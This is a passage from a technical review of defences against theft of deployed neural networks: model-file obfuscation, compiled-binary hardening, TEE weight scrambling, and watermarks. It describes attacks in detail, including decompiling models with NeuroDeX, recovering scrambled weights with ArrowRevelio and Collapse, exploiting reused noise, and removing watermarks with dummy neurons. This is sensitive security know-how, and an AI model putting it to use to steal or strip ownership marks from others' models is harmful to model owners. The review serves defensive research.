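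In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (October 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues propose giving each user a different version of the model. Their scheme, VeilNN, adds neurons and layers, splits some layers and merges others. It also slightly changes the weights, so that each version makes somewhat different mistakes. This goes beyond strict structural obfuscation because it changes the outputs too. At the recommended settings, performance on the original task deviated by an average of 3.29%.

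The researchers tried five kinds of adversarial attack on several types of image classifier. On average, 49.19% of the attacks failed when an adversarial example was transferred from one version to another, so about half still worked. The paper also calls this figure a reduction in attack success, although it defines it as the share of attacks that failed. An attacker who held the original model succeeded 80.03% of the time, and one who held a single user's version succeeded 45.51% of the time. Zhang and colleagues recognise that someone could reconstruct the original by comparing several users' versions, and they rearrange the layers partly for this reason. They report success rates for three levels of attacker knowledge, none of which includes such a comparison.

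The experiments also compare VeilNN with ModelObfuscator and with CustomDLCoder, a tool that replaces the model file with generated program code. Both gave partial protection against model extraction, but neither stopped adversarial examples from transferring between devices. VeilNN blocked the direct extraction methods in this comparison, but its main results concern the transfer of adversarial examples and don't measure how well a stolen copy would perform.

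### Decompiling a network

Owners can also use a deep-learning compiler such as TVM or Glow to turn the network into a stand-alone program that needs no model file. The program contains machine instructions and has no table of layers for an attacker to read. An attacker can try to recover the network from the program with a decompiler.

*NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) first uses Ghidra, a general-purpose decompiler, to translate a model's machine code into something like ordinary source code. Each operator (a step such as a convolution or a ReLU) usually has its own function, and a language model, GPT-4o, reads the function to identify the operator. For example, if the code keeps multiplying by 0.020408, which is 1/49, the operator is probably averaging over 7 by 7 squares. NeuroDeX then runs the program and records which memory each function uses. When one function writes to an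 address and another reads from it, the two operators are connected.

The researchers tested 96 programs compiled from 12 models. For the 88 with ordinary weights, the recovered networks matched the originals almost exactly after the researchers corrected a few errors. The other eight were quantized, meaning the compiler had rounded their weights to whole numbers to save memory, and their recovered networks gave the same top answer as the original in 72% of cases. In some quantized programs, the scaling factors were mixed with other multiplications. NeuroDeX dealt with this by sending the program queries and training only the unknown factors, keeping the recovered weights fixed.

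Earlier decompilers had narrower uses. NeuroScope, which traces memory use on small devices, supports only 12 types of operator and handles compiler optimisations poorly. BTD handles the optimisations, but it identifies operators with a classifier that must be trained separately for each compiler version. Li and colleagues found that about 58% of its training data for TVM also appeared in its test data. After they removed the overlap and retrained it, BTD identified between 55% and 80% of operators, depending on the compiler version and settings. NeuroDeX itself assumes that the program came from a standard compiler and that nobody has deliberately disguised it.

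### Disguising the compiled program

General-purpose obfuscators, which software companies have long used to protect ordinary programs, do little for neural networks. In *Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues applied four of these obfuscators to six models and attacked the results with an extended version of BTD, which recovered 98.5% of the operators.

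One reason is that ordinary programs branch, doing different things for different inputs, and obfuscators add false branches to confuse the analyst. A compiled network has practically no such branches, so an attacker can find all the code that matters by running it once on random numbers. Some obfuscators also make arithmetic more complicated, but their methods work on whole numbers and networks mostly use fractions. The strongest obfuscators also made the models extremely slow. Tigress made them between 194 and 633 times slower. Loki made two small models more than 1,700 times slower, and the other four never finished running.

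NeuroShield, the researchers' own tool, makes three changes that suit neural networks better. It fuses several operators into one function, so function boundaries no longer match operator boundaries. It inserts fake operators behind branches. It also reorders the loops inside an operator, so the attacker has to record far more instructions to see how the program computes a single output number.

The branches rely on a neuron's values normally staying within a certain range. Suppose one neuron always gave values between 1.5 and 2.5 on the training data. NeuroShield adds a test to the program that runs the real operator if the value is in that range, one fake operator if it is below 1.5, and another if it is above 2.5. BTD feeds the program random numbers, which tend to push the neuron out of its usual range, so BTD analyses the wrong operator.

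| Protection | Functions BTD recovered, vision models | Functions BTD recovered, language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 of 82 | 464 of 464 |
| OLLVM, a general-purpose obfuscator | 82 of 82 | 464 of 464 |
| Loop reordering only | 82 of 82 | 464 of 464 |
| Fusion only | 4 of 33 | 265 of 426 |
| Fusion and fake operators | 1 of 33 | 201 of 426 |

With both fusion and fake operators, the recovery rate was 3.03% for the vision models and 47.18% for the language models, which include one model of protein sequences. The defence is weaker for language models because they contain many points where several paths join or split, and NeuroShield can't easily fuse the operators there. Loop reordering alone did not prevent any recovery, but it made the attack take about three to four times as long.

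NeuroShield slowed the models by 7.8% to 36.1% and enlarged their program files by up to 201.8%. It can also change a model's answers when a genuine input pushes a neuron outside the range that the training data produced. About 4% of the protein model's test inputs went out of range, and its accuracy fell from 89.31% to 85.96%. The other five models lost less than half a percentage point. Zhong and colleagues recommend widening the ranges by about 50% to prevent these losses.

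An attacker who understood NeuroShield would use valid inputs instead of random ones. For a photo app, these could be photographs, which would normally send the program down the real branches. Zhong and colleagues argue that attackers rarely know what valid inputs look like, since the user's side often prepares the data before the compiled network receives it. This argument is reasonable if an attacker has broken into a server and found only the network. It's much weaker for a phone app, because the app contains the preparation code and the phone has a camera. The researchers didn't test an attacker who uses valid inputs. If such inputs cancelled the effect of the fake branches, fusion would be the main obstacle left, and with fusion alone BTD recovered 12.12% of the functions in vision models and 62.21% in language models.

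In a more laborious attack, a program called angr spent five days trying to solve the conditions on the branches. It fully resolved one function out of 34. On code protected by the general-purpose obfuscator Fusor, it resolved 82 out of 87. The fake branches therefore resist someone who tries to work them out from the code, but they don't help against someone who can supply a realistic input.

### Obfuscating the arithmetic itself

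In July 2026, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for Deep Neural Network Binaries with Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Obfuscation*, found a way to apply the whole-number methods to networks. Mixed Boolean-arithmetic replaces a simple sum with an equivalent mixture of arithmetic and operations on individual bits. For whole numbers,

x + y = (x OR y) + (x AND y)

where OR and AND compare the two numbers bit by bit. This fails on floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for fractions, because their bits encode a sign, a scale and a list of digits separately.

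The tool, FLOB, first converts the fractions into whole numbers. To add 2.5 and 1.75, for example, one can multiply both by 4 to get 10 and 7, which are 1010 and 0111 in binary. OR gives 1111, or 15, and AND gives 0010, or 2. Adding 15 and 2 gives 17, and dividing by 4 gives 4.25, the right answer. FLOB uses much longer, randomly generated expressions, and numbers more than 2,000 bits long so that it never has to round during the calculation. In 12,500 tests per model, the outputs were always identical to the original model's.

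BTD recovered 4.51% of functions from programs protected by FLOB. Hu and colleagues report that this is more than 30 percentage points below the rate for NeuroShield, though they took that rate from NeuroShield's own paper and didn't rerun the system. They also tested three tools that simplify the kind of obfuscated arithmetic FLOB uses. Even at FLOB's mildest setting, the tools solved 64.7%, 57.1% and 36.2% of the expressions, well below the rates reported in the tools' own papers.

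Protecting all the floating-point operations made models 62 times slower on average, and protecting only a tenth of them still made models about 40 times slower. At the 62-fold slowdown, an image classifier that normally takes 16 milliseconds would take about a second. That might be acceptable for an app that checks one photograph at a time, but it is too slow for live video.

The attacks again used tools written for other purposes. The simplification tools were designed mainly for whole-number expressions. In the researchers' worked example, the program converts two fractions, performs a disguised addition and converts the result back. An attacker who recognised the conversion routines could record the numbers going in and coming out, and see that 2.5 and 1.75 had become 4.25 without untangling the steps in between. XSMIR, one of the three tools, works from inputs and outputs and solved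 about a third of the expressions, but it doesn't look for FLOB's conversions. Hu and colleagues expect FLOB's complicated memory use to hinder NeuroScope, but they didn't test this because NeuroScope's published code lacked instructions and depended on a compiler that is no longer maintained.

### Reading the architecture from side effects

Memory traffic is especially informative to a side-channel attacker because each layer has to read its weights and write its output. For example, a convolution with 3 × 3 filters and 128 output channels that reads 73,728 weights must have 64 input channels, since 3 × 3 × 128 × 64 = 73,728. NeuroDeX uses the same relation when it monitors a program's memory, but a side-channel attacker has to estimate these quantities from outside the program, with more error.

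Hu and colleagues mention two attacks that went further. The Hermes attack extracted complete models by intercepting unencrypted data on PCIe, the connection between a computer's main processor and its graphics chip. Other researchers used power measurements to reverse-engineer networks on specialised chips, even though the designs were encrypted.

The disguises for model files offer hardly any protection against side-channel attacks, since the chip still does almost the same work, and an extra layer that needs almost no computation leaves little trace. *DynaMO* reports no side-channel tests and concedes that its method may not work against such attacks, because the disguised model uses resources in much the same pattern as the original. NeuroShield and FLOB change the amount and order of the work considerably more, but their tests covered only attackers who had the program.

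NeurObfuscator, a tool from 2021, is designed to counter side-channel attacks. According to Zhou and colleagues, it changes the network's processor and memory use, which the attacker measures. Such a defence has to make the chip do additional or different work, so better concealment takes more time or energy. An attacker who had the tool could also use it to disguise many known networks, record their traces and train a program to recover the original architectures. A convincing test of any side-channel defence would have to include such an attacker.

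### When the architecture is already public

Many models' architectures are not secret, although all these experiments treat them as if they were. Eight of the ten models in the tests of ModelObfuscator and DynaMO came from a public collection. The two from real apps may not have been very original either. On Zhou and colleagues' scale of structural similarity, which runs from 0 to 1, the fruit model scored 0.98 against MobileNet, a public network for phones, and the skin cancer model scored 0.99. The scale is crude, since it also gives 0.99 when comparing MNASNet with EfficientNet, two different public designs. Still, MobileNet would be a good first guess for an attacker trying to work out the architecture of either app's model.

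A partial recovery is more useful to an attacker who suspects that the model uses a public design. That attacker only has to recover enough to recognise the design and can then look up the rest, whereas an attacker facing a new design must recover every layer and connection. Recovering 47.18% of the functions in a language model might be enough to recognise it, because these models repeat similar blocks many times. A rough sequence of layers from a side channel might also be enough.

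A public base model could also help attackers undo the scaling in DynaMO. DynaMO argues that attackers can't detect the scaling unless they know the original weights. But fine-tuning often changes weights only slightly, so someone with the public base model knows them approximately. If they divided a scaled layer's weights by the corresponding public weights, the results would all be roughly equal to the secret scaling factor. The same calculation threatens KeyObf, because a layer's scaling factor reveals the correction it needs, though neither paper tests this attack.

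Hiding a model's connection to a public model can still be useful. It stopped Smart App Attack, which needs a related public model to create adversarial examples. Owners who have developed a new architecture also have a reason to hide it, since attackers can't look it up. But for the owner of a fine-tuned public model, hiding the architecture helps only as long as the attacker can't read the weights.

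## Experiments on scrambling weights before they reach an untrusted processor

The owner of a fine-tuned public model needs to keep its weights secret, and on a customer's device the natural place for them is a TEE. But TEEs are slow. Xiong, Sun and colleagues report in *LoRO* (2025) that language models took on average 112 times as long as usual when they ran entirely inside one.

Designers therefore send the large multiplications to a graphics chip and leave only lighter steps, such as activation functions, in the TEE. The attacker can read everything on the graphics chip, so the secrecy of the owner's model depends on how well the weights sent there are scrambled.

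The earliest designs kept a few layers in the TEE and left the rest outside, unprotected. Zhang and colleagues found in *No Privacy Left Outside* that these partitions were vulnerable because an attacker could combine the exposed layers with a public model. The best place to split the network also varied between models and datasets. They proposed choosing the split before training, so that the private data affects only small added parts that fit inside the TEE.

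NNSplitter hides far less, replacing about 0.002% of the weights with wrong values and keeping the right ones in the TEE. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) describes how an attacker can find the replacements. A trained layer's weights form a smooth curve when sorted by size, and the replaced weights show up as clusters that break the curve. The attacker then only has to retrain those few weights.

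### Why a completely random mask is pointless

Most later designs scramble every weight that leaves the TEE. Suppose a layer has to multiply an input X by a weight table W, in which each column holds one neuron's incoming weights. The owner could add a table R of random numbers and give the graphics chip only W + R. The chip would return

X(W + R) = XW + XR

and the TEE would subtract XR to get the right answer. This hides the weights well, since an independent random number covers each one. But R is as large as W, so computing XR takes as much work as computing XW. For a table of 768 by 768, either product needs 589,824 multiplications per row of input. The TEE might as well have done the original multiplication itself.

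A useful scramble therefore needs some regularity that lets the TEE undo it with little computation. In a September 2026 study of weight obfuscation, Zhou and colleagues examined seven published schemes (NNSplitter, Magnitude, LoRO, TransLinkGuard, Soter, TSQP and ArrowCloak) and found that all of them scramble weights with the same four operations.

| Operation | Table on the graphics chip | How the TEE corrects the result | Schemes |
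|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mask S: change a small share of the weights | W + S | Subtract XS, which is quick because S is mostly zeros | NNSplitter, Magnitude |
| Low-rank mask L: add combinations of a few secret columns | W + L | Multiply X by those few columns, then combine and subtract | LoRO, ArrowCloak |
| Column scaling D: multiply each column by its own factor | WD | Divide each column of the result by its factor | Soter, TSQP, ArrowCloak |
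| Permutation Π: reorder the columns | WΠ | Put the columns of the result back in order | TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak |

The rank of a mask is the number of secret columns it uses. At rank 2, the TEE needs 3,072 multiplications per row of input for the 768 by 768 table, about half a percent of the original number.

Zhou and colleagues prove that any affordable combination of the four operations, in any order, reduces to one general form:

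(W + S + L)DΠ

Reordering and scaling a table's columns gives the same result in either order, provided the scaling factors are rearranged to match. A sparse mask stays sparse when its columns are scaled, and two low-rank masks add up to another low-rank mask. Adding more rounds of these operations therefore only makes the masks larger, and an attack that works on the general form works on the whole family.

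Even corrections that need little computation can take up much of the running time. Zhou and colleagues built a prototype and timed one block of BERT, a small language model, with ArrowCloak's scrambling. The block took 923 milliseconds, of which correcting the results took about 461, moving data between the processors about 390, and the multiplications on the graphics chip about 6, so a faster graphics chip would hardly help. A commercial version should be much faster, because the prototype ran Python inside the TEE and sent data through sockets.

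### What scaling and reordering leave visible

Scaling a column of weights changes its length as a vector, and reordering changes its place in the file, but neither changes its direction. Fine-tuning usually doesn't change the direction much either, so an attacker can compare the scrambled columns with those of the public base model.

The following example has two neurons with three incoming weights each. The owner fine-tunes the public weights slightly, multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 5, and then swaps the two columns.

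| Version | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Public base model | (4, 1, 2) | (1, 3, 1) |
| After fine-tuning | (4.2, 1, 2) | (1, 2.8, 1) |
| Scaled and swapped | (5, 14, 5) | (8.4, 2, 4) |
| Scaled and swapped, with a mask | (5, 14, 65) | (8.4, 2, −36) |

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of whether two columns point the same way. It is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. In the third row, the first column has a similarity of 1.00 to the second public column and 0.61 to the first. The second column has a similarity of 1.00 to the first public column and 0.58 to the second. The attacker can immediately see that the owner swapped the columns, and can estimate the scaling factors by comparing their lengths.

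Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, used this observation to build an attack called ArrowMatch. It matches every exposed column to the public column with the most similar direction, then adjusts the lengths using outputs collected from the protected model. The attack works on five widely used types of lightweight scrambling because they all preserve directions.

### ArrowCloak's shared mask

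The same paper proposes ArrowCloak as a defence. It scales each column, adds a different multiple of one secret column v to each, and then reorders the columns. The last row of the table shows the result when v = (0, 0, 20) and the owner adds 3v to one column and subtracts 2v from the other. The first exposed column is now more similar to the first public column (0.54) than to the second (0.51), which is its correct match. The other exposed column also matches the wrong public column, so ArrowMatch would put them in the wrong order.

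The TEE can still correct the result easily. For the input (1, 2, 1), the graphics chip returns 98 and −23.6. The TEE multiplies the input by v once, which gives 20, then subtracts 3 × 20 from the first result and adds 2 × 20 to the second. This leaves 38 and 16.4, which it divides by the scaling factors to get 7.6 and 8.2, the fine-tuned model's outputs in swapped order.

However, the mask changes only the third number in each column. An attacker who ignores that number is left with (5, 14) and (8.4, 2), which again match the right public columns with a similarity of 1.00. In a real table, v affects all the numbers, but every mask still lies along the same direction. An attacker who finds that direction can remove it from all the columns.

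ArrowRevelio, the attack in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, estimates the direction of v with a singular value decomposition, which finds the direction along which a table's columns vary most. ArrowCloak's masks are much larger than ordinary weights, so this is almost exactly the direction of v. Across three models, the estimate was off by at most 0.032 degrees. The attack removes this direction from both the exposed and public columns, then finds the best one-to-one matching between them. It then estimates how much each column was scaled and masked, and reverses both changes. The result keeps most of the owner's fine-tuning because the attack uses the public weights only to guide these estimates.

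ArrowRevelio recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the hidden ordering in six tests, which covered image and text classification, medical image segmentation and image generation. It needed no queries to the protected model and no training data. On BERT, the whole attack took about 12 seconds.

| Model and task | Original accuracy | Recovered model's accuracy | Same answer as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
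| ViT, 100 kinds of image | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT, positive or negative reviews | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, positive or negative reviews | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

Recovery was less exact for the image generators. Given the same prompt and random seed, the recovered emoji model drew the same main subject as the original, but with different accessories, backgrounds and outlines. These differences would matter much less to a thief than to a researcher trying to reproduce the model.

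### Why the argument from learning with errors fails

Wang and colleagues had argued that nobody could efficiently recover ArrowCloak's weights, because doing so amounts to solving learning with errors (LWE). Their argument starts from the equation

public weights = exposed weights × secret + (public weights − fine-tuned weights)

where the secret is the table that undoes the scrambling. The attacker knows the public and exposed weights, so this has the shape of an LWE problem, with the changes made by fine-tuning as the small errors.

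The main flaw is that the argument runs in the wrong direction. Proving that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as LWE requires showing that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. Wang and colleagues show only that ArrowCloak can be written as an LWE problem, and easy problems can often be written as hard ones. For example, finding a factor of an even number is a factoring problem, but it is easy because 2 is always a factor.

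*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* also finds that the rewritten equation doesn't hold. LWE uses whole numbers, so the argument multiplies each table by a large scale factor and rounds it. The product of two scaled tables then contains the scale factor squared, while the other terms contain it only once, and the argument doesn't correct for this. Standard LWE also needs a uniformly random table and errors independent of it, but in ArrowCloak both depend on the owner's fine-tuned weights.

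Wang and colleagues had supported their argument by checking that the changes made by fine-tuning follow a bell curve, as LWE errors often do. In the later tests, all 73 protected layers of BERT passed this check, but only one of ViT's 48 did. The attack recovered BERT's entire ordering even though every protected layer had passed.

### Masks with more secret columns

A model owner using ArrowCloak could use many secret columns instead of one. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* tested this on BERT, where most columns have 768 numbers. The last column of the table below compares the amount of arithmetic the TEE does to remove the masks with the amount it would do to run all the protected layers itself.

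| Rank of the mask | Ordering recovered | Same answer as the original | TEE's correction work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

At rank 512, the attacker still recovers almost the whole ordering, because 256 directions remain unmasked and those are enough to match the columns. But two thirds of each column now lies in directions where the attacker can't separate the mask from the owner's fine-tuning. The recovered model agrees with the original 48% of the time on a task with two possible answers, which is no better than guessing. However, at this rank the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without the graphics chip, which is also the problem with a completely random mask.

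These figures come from an attack that uses no training data. A thief with such data could fine-tune the recovered model, which might make up part of the loss at the middle ranks. The 74% figure may therefore overstate the protection available at half the overhead of running everything in the TEE.

### Attacking the whole family

Zhou and colleagues designed their attack, Collapse, for the general form (W + S + L)DΠ. Many schemes change their secret keys every few rounds so that an attacker can't build up knowledge of one key. Collapse exploits these changes, because each one gives the attacker a differently scrambled version of the same weights. The experiments kept the sparse mask fixed and changed everything else.

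The attack first works out which columns in two versions come from the same original. Suppose the masks have rank 2 and the attacker takes 32 columns from each version. If both sets come from the same 32 originals, the 64 columns span 36 directions, 32 from the originals and two from each version's mask. Each column in the second set without a partner in the first adds one more. The attacker counts the directions with a routine calculation and swaps columns until the count falls to 36. Removing columns one at a time from the matching sets then shows which columns pair up.

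In the next stage, the attacker finds the low-rank masks. Two separate groups of columns from the same two versions have different originals but contain the same mask directions, so any directions the groups share must belong to the masks. The attacker does this for two pairs of versions because one pair reveals what the other pair's masks hide.

Only the last stage uses the public base model. The attacker matches the cleaned columns to the public ones by direction and corrects their lengths. The weights that still differ most from the public model are probably the ones the sparse mask changed, so the attacker replaces them with public values. Fine-tuning on up to 1% of the task's training data removes much of the remaining error.

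Across ten combinations of model and task, the surrogates' average accuracy ranged from 89.97% for the full general form to 90.63% for LoRO. The average was 91.1% with the unprotected weights and 62.5% for the black-box baseline. The surrogate was within three percentage points of the unprotected model's accuracy or better in all 60 tests. Xiong and colleagues reported that LoRO kept a thief's accuracy to 0.94 times the reference level, compared with at least 3.37 times for earlier schemes, but their tests predate Collapse.

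Most of the results come from single runs. A few surrogates scored slightly higher than the unprotected model, which suggests that differences of about a point are noise, but the 28-point gap between the surrogates and the baseline is much too large to be chance. A more serious limitation is that Zhou and colleagues tested only how each scheme transforms its weight tables, not its other protections. TSQP, for instance, also trains the exposed model to differ from the original, but the tests represent it only by column scaling.

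For schemes that use changing low-rank masks, Collapse also assumes that the attacker can collect at least four versions. An owner who changes keys more often may therefore be helping the attacker. Never changing them wouldn't make ArrowCloak secure, though, because ArrowRevelio needs only one version.

The assumption that matters most to an owner is that the attacker has the public base model. When the researchers gave ArrowRevelio an independently trained GPT-2 instead, it recovered 0.09% of the ordering, and the resulting model answered 51.83% of questions correctly on a two-choice task. An attacker can tell when they have the wrong base, because few columns have a clear match, and can try another. This doesn't help if the owner trained the model from scratch, because it then has no public base.

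### Reused noise

Owners who train from scratch face a different attack. TransLinkGuard reorders each layer's weights differently, so the TEE has to reorder the numbers that pass between layers to match. An attacker who could compare these numbers before and after this reordering could work out the secret order. To prevent this, the TEE adds random noise to the numbers before it reorders them and sends them to the graphics chip, then subtracts the noise's effect from the result. *SpliTEE* (2026) describes an earlier system, Slalom, that uses the same kind of noise to hide the user's data.

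To calculate the noise's effect, the TEE must multiply the noise by the layer's weights, which again takes as much work as the original multiplication. Saini, Jiang and Liu timed this in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026), running LLaMA-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on a server with a TEE. With fresh noise each time, the first word of a reply took 187 seconds to appear.

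A shortcut reduces this to 3.61 seconds. The TEE prepares a small set of noise columns, perhaps ten, and computes their effects in advance. For each new input, it mixes the columns in random proportions and their effects in the same proportions. The noise differs each time, but it is always a combination of the same ten directions, out of more than 14,000.

The attacker controls the graphics chip, so they can send the TEE made-up numbers in place of real results. If they send zeros, the TEE returns only noise, and about a dozen attempts reveal all ten directions of that noise. The attacker can then filter the noise out, send a list with a single 1, and see where the 1 comes out. They repeat this for each position until they have the secret order. This took about six minutes per layer for LLaMA-3 8B, and the method also worked on layers the size of those in a model with 405 billion weights.

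This attacker is more active than those in the tests of ArrowRevelio and Collapse, who follow the rules and only observe. Saini and colleagues also ran the attack on a simulation of a system like TransLinkGuard, and they argue that a practical version would need the shortcut. An owner who could accept the delay, or whose model was small enough, could use fresh noise and be safe from this attack. Preparing more noise columns would not help much, since a TEE with 128 MB of memory could hold at most about 56 per layer for this model.

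### Mixing the columns together

All four operations in the general form leave each exposed column recognisably derived from one original column. Zhou and colleagues therefore propose an extended scheme that combines two original columns in each exposed column and mixes rows in a similar way. The TEE can still undo this with little computation. In the prototype, a protected block of BERT took 903 milliseconds, slightly less than with ArrowCloak.

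Against this scheme, Collapse produced surrogates with an average accuracy of 62.2%, about the same as the black-box baseline, but results varied widely between tests. On one task, the surrogate for a small Qwen language model reached 66.94%, compared with a baseline of 51.17%, so the scrambled weights still helped the attacker considerably. The surrogate for ViT reached 53.40%, well below its baseline of 68.44%. A real attacker would discard that surrogate and train one from the public model. An attacker who kept the better of these two options in each of the nine tests would average 65.6%, compared with 62.4% for the baseline alone.

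Collapse also wasn't designed for mixed columns. Zhou and colleagues say so and make no general claim of security. If the owner mixed only the columns, an attacker could try every pair of public columns to see which combination best fits an exposed one. A table with 768 columns has 294,528 pairs, which a computer can search quickly. Mixing the rows as well and adding masks makes the search harder, but nobody will know how much harder until someone builds an attack for the purpose. ArrowCloak looked just as strong when it had been tested only against ArrowMatch.

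GroupCover, a scheme from 2024, mixes groups of weight columns. This hides directions better than simple scaling but adds more overhead. However, it groups columns by how close they are to one another, not at random. Zhou and colleagues point out that fine-tuned columns stay close to the public ones, so the public base model may help an attacker guess which columns belong together, though they didn't test this. In *MirageNet*'s experiments, a thief attacking GroupCover reached 1.14 times the black-box baseline, compared with 2.25 times for Soter and 2.6 times with no protection.

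Zheng and colleagues report a better result for their own scheme for image networks, ConvShatter. It subtracts a secret combination of random filters from each of a layer's filters (the small weight tables that a convolution slides over an image), adds decoys and shuffles everything. The graphics chip computes with all the pieces, and the TEE assembles the answer. In tests on AlexNet, an older image classifier, ConvShatter ran at 72% of the speed of a plain split between the two processors, compared with 56% for GroupCover.

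The thief reached only 0.56 times the black-box baseline against ConvShatter. An attacker can always reach the baseline by ignoring the scrambled weights, so this low figure mostly indicates that the attack used them poorly, rather than that the protection is excellent. The scheme also has a weakness much like ArrowCloak's. Its efficient version subtracts the same combination from every filter in a layer, so subtracting one exposed filter from another cancels that combination and leaves the difference between the two original filters, with only their channels shuffled. Zheng and colleagues published in January 2026, before ArrowRevelio and Collapse, and didn't test an attack of this kind. Their paper is also a rough draft, with a note in the abstract to fill in the true overhead figure, so its numbers need confirming.

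*Amulet* (2025) mixes the weights far more thoroughly. It multiplies the weight table by dense random tables on both sides, so that every exposed number depends on the entire original table. Undoing this after every layer would take too much computation, so the output stays masked in the form that the next linear layer takes as input. This works for plain multiplications, but activation functions such as ReLU don't commute with mixing and need separate treatment.

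Wang, Guan and colleagues, who propose another new defence in *SLIM*, write that existing schemes with security guarantees are slow and that the efficient ones are insecure. Chiang and colleagues designed MOSAIC, released in July 2026, to provide such a guarantee. zkSecurity describes it as a way to outsource the multiplications of language models with around 70 billion weights, using masks whose security rests on LWE and learning parity with noise. Chiang and colleagues had also noticed a flaw in ArrowCloak's use of LWE, though they didn't try to recover the weights it protects.

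## Experiments that use structural obfuscation to defeat watermarks

A thief who has copied a watermarked model can use the same structural obfuscation as an owner to stop the owner's software from finding a white-box watermark. Changes that don't alter the model's outputs suit the thief especially well because they preserve its accuracy.

### How an owner writes and reads the mark

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, hid a message in one convolutional layer of an image classifier. Each filter in such a layer reads several input channels, and each channel is the output of one filter in the layer below. The researchers average the weights over all the filters in the layer. This leaves a list w, with one number for each input channel and each position within a filter. The owner reads the message with a secret matrix X of random numbers,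 which has one row for each bit. Bit j is

b_j = 1 if Σᵢ X_ji wᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

To embed the message, the owner adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

E = E₀ + λE_R

E₀ is the network's usual error on its task. E_R is a penalty that grows when a bit comes out wrong or only barely right, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. A large network has many equally good settings of its weights, so the extra term does little harm. With a 256-bit message, the classifier's test error was 7.97%, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked one. When the message was written into an already trained network, the test error rose to 10.57% at the mildest setting that made every bit readable.

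The watermark survived ordinary changes to the model. Fine-tuning caused no bit errors, and neither did deleting the smallest 65% of the layer's weights. Deleting 80% caused errors in two of the 256 bits.

The message the owner reads depends on the order of the numbers in w. Suppose w is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), with one number per input channel, and the rows of X are (1, −1, 2) and (−1, 1, 1). The two sums are 0.9 and −0.6, so the message is 10. Reordering the filters in the marked layer doesn't change w, because the owner averages over them. But if the thief reorders the filters in the layer below, the marked layer's input channels change order too, and w might become (−0.2, 0.1, 0.5). The sums are then 0.7 and 0.8, and the owner reads 11.

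Uchida and colleagues warned that restructuring a network without changing its function might be a severe attack, and left it for later work. *HufuNet* (2021) listed three such attacks: reordering channels, rescaling them and adding new ones. *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (2021) proposed a remedy for reordering. The owner prepares inputs that reveal the neurons' original order and uses them to restore it before reading the watermark.

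### Dummy neurons

Yan, Pan and colleagues built an attack that adds "dummy neurons" to a network (*Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, 2023). These are groups of neurons that can be added without changing the network's output for any input.

The two-neuron network from the first section can illustrate the three constructions. When x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, neuron A outputs 6. Its outgoing weight is 5, so it contributes 30 to the network's output.

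| Construction | What the thief adds or changes | Effect on the output when x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero weights | Neuron C computes 4x₁ + 3x₂ and has an outgoing weight of 0 | 15·0 = 0 |
| Cancelling group | Neurons C and D both compute x₁ + x₂, with outgoing weights of 3 and −3 | 4·3 − 4·3 = 0 |
| Split neuron | Two copies of A replace it, with outgoing weights of 7 and −2 | 6·7 − 6·2 = 30, the same as 6·5 |

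An owner can easily spot a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. The other two constructions use ordinary-looking weights, but the neurons in each group have identical incoming weights. The attack hides this similarity by rescaling the neurons' weights. For example, D could compute 2x₁ + 2x₂ and have an outgoing weight of −1.5. The attack also shuffles the dummy neurons among the real ones and can enlarge the filters.

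The attack works backwards from the last hidden layer to the first, which hides the duplicates further. Adding dummy neurons to a lower layer gives every neuron in the layer above new incoming weights, and these can differ between two duplicates because the signals they carry cancel out.

### The effect on nine watermarks

Yan and colleagues tested nine published watermarking schemes against a thief who needs no training data, does no training and doesn't know which watermark the model carries. Five of the schemes hide the message in the weights or in the pattern of which weights are zero. One of these, RIGA, reads the message with a small trained network instead of the secret matrix that Uchida and colleagues used. Two other schemes hide the message in activations. DeepSigns, for instance, averages a layer's outputs on secret inputs and multiplies the averages by a secret matrix. The last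 two use passports, secret inputs that the owner runs through a layer to produce the scale factors for the next step. The signs of these factors encode the message.

| Scheme | Where the message is | Accuracy before and after | Bit error rate after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy Residuals | Weights | 55.05% | 57.57% |
| RIGA | Weights | 95.90% | 76.04% |
| DeepSigns | Activations | 89.94% | 47.59% |
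| DeepIPR | Passport | 67.94% | 51.25% |
| Passport-aware normalization | Passport | 74.78% | 56.17% |

When an attacker added dummy neurons equal to half the original number to a model watermarked with DeepIPR, the owner's message "this is my signature" came out as a string of meaningless characters. In most cases, though, adding less than 5% of the original number was enough to defeat a watermarking scheme.

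Part of this success came from a mismatch in size. Extra neurons in the layer below make w longer, so it no longer fits the matrix X and the owner's software stops. Only one of the nine schemes, Greedy Residuals, could run as published. An owner could fix the mismatch quite easily, so the researchers added a step that discards the neurons with the smallest weights until the layer has its original size. Most messages were still unreadable. The exception was Lottery, which stores a QR code in the pattern of zero weights. The paper describes it as robust once the software handles the sizes properly.

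The paper rescales many of its error rates so that, for each scheme, 50% is the point at which the owner would have to give up the claim. It doesn't always specify which scale a figure uses, so the table is a rough guide. RIGA's 76% error rate is well above random guessing on either scale, possibly because the trained network that reads the watermark outputs a fixed, wrong pattern when its input is unlike its training data.

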